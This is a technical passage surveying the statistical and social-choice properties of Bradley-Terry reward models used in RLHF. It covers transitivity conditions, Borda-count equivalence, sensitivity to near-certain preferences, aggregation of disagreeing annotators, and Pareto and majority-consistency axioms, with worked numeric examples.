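Bradley-Terry requires more than the absence of cycles. If A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, looked for violations in pooled judgments of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. They split a reward's excess loss into one part from treating different responses as identical and another from preferences that no single score can fit. The second part grew as the representation distinguished more responses. This suggests that real preferences violate the condition, although small samples can also produce apparent cycles by chance.

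With unlimited data and an unrestricted final scoring function, a richer representation can't make the total loss worse, because the reward can ignore the added distinctions. Dong and colleagues conclude that it can. In their example, three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next two thirds of the time. A representation that merges two of the responses has the same lowest excess loss as one that separates all three, 0.057 per comparison. The loss is classified as lost information in the first case and as irreconcilable preferences in the second. An intermediate representation size often did best in their experiments, which must have another cause, such as limited data or restrictions on the reward.

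Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that the odds of choosing response A over response B do not depend on what else is available. Suppose half of people prefer A to B, and a developer adds a near-copy of B. The people who preferred A will probably still choose it, while the others split between the two versions of B. The odds of A against B then rise from 1 to 1 to about 2 to 1. Plackett-Luce keeps them at 1 to 1 and predicts that each response gets a third of the choices. A model with normal noise fit sushi rankings and election ballots better, but this is only indirect evidence against the assumption because that model also had extra parameters.

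The model also assumes that the same link function, the curve that turns reward gaps into probabilities, applies to everybody. Suppose everyone agrees that A is better than B and B is better than C. Half the annotators judge carefully, with reward gaps of 3 between neighbours, and the other half click at random. A then beats B 72.6% of the time, B beats C equally often, and A beats C 74.9% of the time. There is no cycle and no difference in taste, but the log-odds around the triangle sum to 0.86 instead of the 0 that the model requires. If people compare all pairs equally often, the unique Bradley-Terry fit predicts 67% for neighbours and 80% for A against C. The gains from models with a separate noise level for each response or prompt are weak evidence on this point, because most of them came with extra labels or margins.

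### Data that satisfy the model by construction

Comparison data can follow Bradley-Terry even if no person has a score in mind. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* considers a developer who draws the preferred response from one distribution, $p_+$, and the rejected response independently from another, $p_-$. The chance of recording a win for A over B is then proportional to $p_+(A)\,p_-(B)$, so the odds of A against B are

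$$\frac{p_+(A)\,p_-(B)}{p_+(B)\,p_-(A)} = \frac{p_+(A)/p_-(A)}{p_+(B)/p_-(B)}.$$

This is a Bradley-Terry model with score $\log(p_+/p_-)$. For example, if a strong language model produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a weak one with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the scores are 0.92, 0 and −0.92. The model is exactly right, but the scores measure which generator a response probably came from. Whether they also measure quality depends on the generators.

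The paper also proves a converse, that any preferences that follow Bradley-Terry could have come from some pair of independent distributions. It suggests checking for dependence between preferred and rejected responses, which can arise when someone writes the preferred response by editing the rejected one. Dependence can signal a bad fit but doesn't prove one. For example, if no two pairs share a response, there are no triangles, and scores can match any probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

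Real datasets also differ in how well their comparisons cover the pairs that the reward will later be used to compare. The same paper trained a linear reward on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested all four rewards on UltraFeedback prompts. Accuracy was 82.2% after training on UltraFeedback itself, 78.4% for SHP, 74.8% for PKU-SafeRLHF and 74.0% for HH-RLHF. The last two contain many comparisons about safety, and they scored much lower than the other two on a measure of how well they covered the test comparisons. The datasets also differ in their prompts and annotators, so coverage may explain only part of the gap.

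### Near-certain preferences make other predictions unstable

A fitted model predicts the outcome for pairs that were never compared by adding reward gaps, and these predictions are fragile when the gaps are large. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives an example in which A beats C with probability 0.99 and C beats B with probability 0.02. Bradley-Terry multiplies the odds, $99 \times (0.02/0.98) \approx 2.02$, and predicts that A beats B 67% of the time.

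Now suppose that two training runs both learn 0.02 correctly, but one learns 0.9801 instead of 0.99 and the other learns 0.9999. Each error is only about one percentage point, but the first model predicts that A beats B 50% of the time and the second predicts 99.5%. (The paper prints 0.96 for the second prediction, but its formula gives 0.995.)

Probabilities near 1 correspond to a wide range of score gaps. A gap of 3.9 gives a probability of 0.9801, and a gap of 9.2 gives 0.9999. Yet when the true probability is 0.99, predicting 0.9801 raises the loss per comparison by only 0.003, and predicting 0.9999 raises it by only 0.036. The optimum is still unique, but the likelihood is almost flat around it, so small changes in the data or stopping the fit early can change the scores a lot.

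Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the sensitivity has no upper limit for any smooth, symmetric link function that approaches 0 and 1 at the extremes. High sensitivity occurs mainly when the known probabilities are close to 0 or 1. By their formula for Bradley-Terry, if the two known probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a small change in the first would change the prediction by more than twice as much in about 7% of cases, and by more than ten times as much in 0.3%. Comparing A with B directly would help, because the estimated gap between them would no longer depend only on two large gaps that nearly cancel.

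### Why the scores follow the Borda count

When people disagree, the rule that observed wins equal expected wins determines whose preferences prevail. Suppose every response meets every other equally often. With unlimited data, the rule becomes

$$\sum_{j\neq i}\eta_{ij} = \sum_{j\neq i}\sigma(r_i-r_j).$$

The left side is the Borda count of response $i$, which is the sum, over every other response, of the share of people who prefer $i$ to it. If we add $\sigma(0)=\tfrac12$ to both sides, the right side becomes $f(r_i)$, where $f(t)=\sum_j \sigma(t-r_j)$ sums over all responses, including $i$. Since $f$ is the same for every response and always increases with $t$, the response with the higher Borda count has the higher score.

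Halpern and colleagues give this proof and trace its central equation to Zermelo. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) restates the result for RLHF, where annotators may differ in ways that the data do not record. The result requires that all responses be compared with the same mix of alternatives. In the 60% cycle, for example, all three Borda counts are equal, but A came first when nobody compared it with C.

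The match with Borda also depends on the logistic function. Suppose people compare every pair of W, X, Y and Z equally often. X and Y each win half of their comparisons with each other. X beats W 50% of the time and Z 97%, Y beats W 58% and Z 90%, and W beats Z 95%. Bradley-Terry and Thurstone's model each have a unique optimum on this data, but they rank X and Y differently. Bradley-Terry puts Y higher because Y's Borda count is 1.98 and X's is 1.97. Thurstone's model puts X higher because it gives more weight to errors on lopsided pairs, so X's result against Z counts for more.

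The Borda order can differ from what most people want. If three of five people rank A, B, C and the other two rank B, C, A, then 60% prefer A to B. But everyone prefers B to C, so the Borda counts are 1.2 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C. With A's score set to 0, the unique Bradley-Terry scores are 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. With $\beta=0.1$, RLHF multiplies the odds of B against A by about 21, although most people prefer A.

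This isn't obviously a mistake, since B is everyone's first or second choice and two of the five people put A last. Halpern and colleagues say Borda favours broadly acceptable responses, but they also report the classic criticism that it favours bland responses over ones that some people love and others hate.

More troublingly, C decides the result. Without it, A leads B by 0.41. C might be only a clumsier paraphrase of B, and sampling from a language model produces many paraphrases, so the number that happen to be in the data can change which answer wins. Hollender and Kraiczy report that Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang found a reweighting of the loss that makes the rewards robust to such near-copies.

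### Strong preferences count for less than their strength

Another way to judge the fitted reward is to ask whether it matches the average of people's own rewards. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, show that it may not even have the same sign. Suppose seven in ten people have a reward for A that is 1 higher than for B, and the other three have one that is 10 lower. The average gap is −2.3. But people choose A with probability

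$$0.7\,\sigma(1) + 0.3\,\sigma(-10) \approx 0.512,$$

so the fitted gap is +0.05. Making the minority's dislike of A even stronger hardly changes the fit, because they already reject A almost every time.

For a linear reward with normally distributed feature differences, Aouad and colleagues derive the distortion exactly. The fitted weights are proportional to an average of people's own weights, in which each person counts in proportion to the variance of their choices, so decisive people count for less. With one feature of variance 1, a person whose weight is 1 contributes 0.21 to this average and a person whose weight is 10 contributes 0.39. As preferences become extremely strong, the contribution levels off at about 0.40. Aouad and colleagues claim that it falls to zero, which is incorrect.

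Their remedy, the sign estimator, chooses the reward that contradicts the fewest observed preferences, ignoring the size of the reward gaps. It recovers the order of the average rewards if people's deviations from the average are symmetric, so that for every person whose reward gap is above the average, another's is equally far below it. In the example above, the deviations are not symmetric and 51.2% of choices favour A, so the sign estimator makes the same error as Bradley-Terry.

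The sign estimator also loses the unique optimum. Any increasing transformation of the scores preserves their order, so it fits equally well. For a linear reward and sufficiently varied comparisons, unlimited data determine the direction of the weights but not their length, so a developer has to set the scale through $\beta$. The loss is a count of errors, so it isn't convex either.

Aouad and colleagues tested the method on simulated people modelled on real users, without imposing symmetry. The angle between the estimated and true average weights fell from 63° to 41°, and the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from 12% to 8%. These results are encouraging, but simulated people may disagree in simpler ways than real ones.

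### Linear rewards can reverse a unanimous preference

If each response's score can vary freely and everyone ranks all the responses, a response that everybody prefers to another always gets the higher score. In every ranking, it beats the other response and every response that the other beats, so its Borda count is higher. Social choice theorists call this requirement Pareto optimality. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a linear reward can violate it.

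Their construction starts with three responses that have two features each: A is (2, 1), B is (1, 1) and C is (0, 0). Seven of ten people value both features equally, and the other three care only about having less of the first, so seven rank the responses A, B, C and three rank them C, B, A. The unique best-fitting linear reward has a weight of 0.58 on the first feature and zero on the second. All ten people would prefer a fourth response D, with features (−1, 2), to C, but the fitted reward scores D 0.58 lower than C.

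Nobody had compared D with C in this example, but Ge and colleagues show that the problem can persist even with a direct comparison. They add near-copies of all three responses and place the copy of C so that it differs from C only very slightly, in a direction everyone likes. The unanimous comparison then has almost no effect on the weights, and the fitted reward still ranks the pair incorrectly. The result holds for a wide class of convex losses, including the logistic loss.

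In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove that no fixed amount of flexibility in the reward solves every case, although a more flexible reward solves any particular one. For polynomial rewards of degree $d$, they construct a counterexample with only three voters and $d(d+1)+2$ responses (8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10). They prove the same for networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given suitable limits on the weights. These are worst cases with carefully placed responses, and the proofs don't show how often such reversals occur in real data.

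Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a fitted linear reward can respect every unanimous preference, including those about unseen responses. This is guaranteed if the comparisons all have the same length and cover all directions in feature space uniformly, and at least two voters value different directions. With such comparisons, each voter's loss depends only on the length of the weight vector and its angle to that voter's weights. If the reward contradicts a unanimous preference, some rotation brings the weight vector closer to every voter's weights and lowers every voter's loss, so the original vector can't be optimal.

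Rescaling the feature differences easily gives them equal lengths, but making their directions uniform is harder. Even if the directions are uniform, uneven lengths can bring the violation back. Dong and colleagues credit Hollender and Kraiczy with a reweighted loss that guarantees both Pareto optimality and agreement with majorities, but Hollender and Kraiczy's paper only suggests reweighting as a way to approach uniform coverage. It also proves that agreement with majorities can fail even with ideal data.

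### Following the majority instead

Pairwise majority consistency requires that whenever the majority preferences form a consistent ranking, the reward follows the majority on every pair. In the five-person example, Bradley-Terry with free scores violated this requirement by ranking B above A. Hollender and Kraiczy question whether the requirement is desirable for linear rewards, because if support for one set of weights fell from 51% to 49%, the reward would have to switch completely to the other set.

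Ge and colleagues propose a rule that satisfies both this requirement and Pareto optimality. It considers only rankings that a linear reward can produce and that respect all unanimous preferences, and it ranks highest the responses that win the most majority contests. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) uses linear programming and proves that any solution of its first program satisfies both requirements. These guarantees cover the order of the responses but not the gaps between their rewards.

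*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defends the ordinary method. Developers often collect a single label per pair, or replace several labels with the majority's choice. Each pair then has a clear winner, and if every pair has one label, Bradley-Terry ranks responses by how many comparisons they win. The paper shows that a response that beats every other comes first, and that Bradley-Terry preserves a consistent majority ranking.

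However, this defence works only where the likelihood has no finite optimum, because after relabelling, a response that the majority prefers to every other has won all its comparisons. In the five-person example, the majority labels put A above B and B above C, as most people want, but no finite gaps between their rewards maximise the likelihood. If each pair has only one label, that label can also disagree with the majority, which happens 40% of the time when 60% of people support the majority choice.

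Majority labels can satisfy Ford's condition only if they contain a cycle. When they do satisfy it, no response beats all the others, and the three-way cycle again gives equal scores. Halpern and colleagues describe an alternative for such preferences, Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy on the pairwise probabilities without a reward. In the 60% cycle, the policy that produces A, B and C equally often is the only one that no other policy beats more than half the time. This policy doesn't depend on how often people compared each pair, but finding it still requires knowing which response wins in each of the three pairs.
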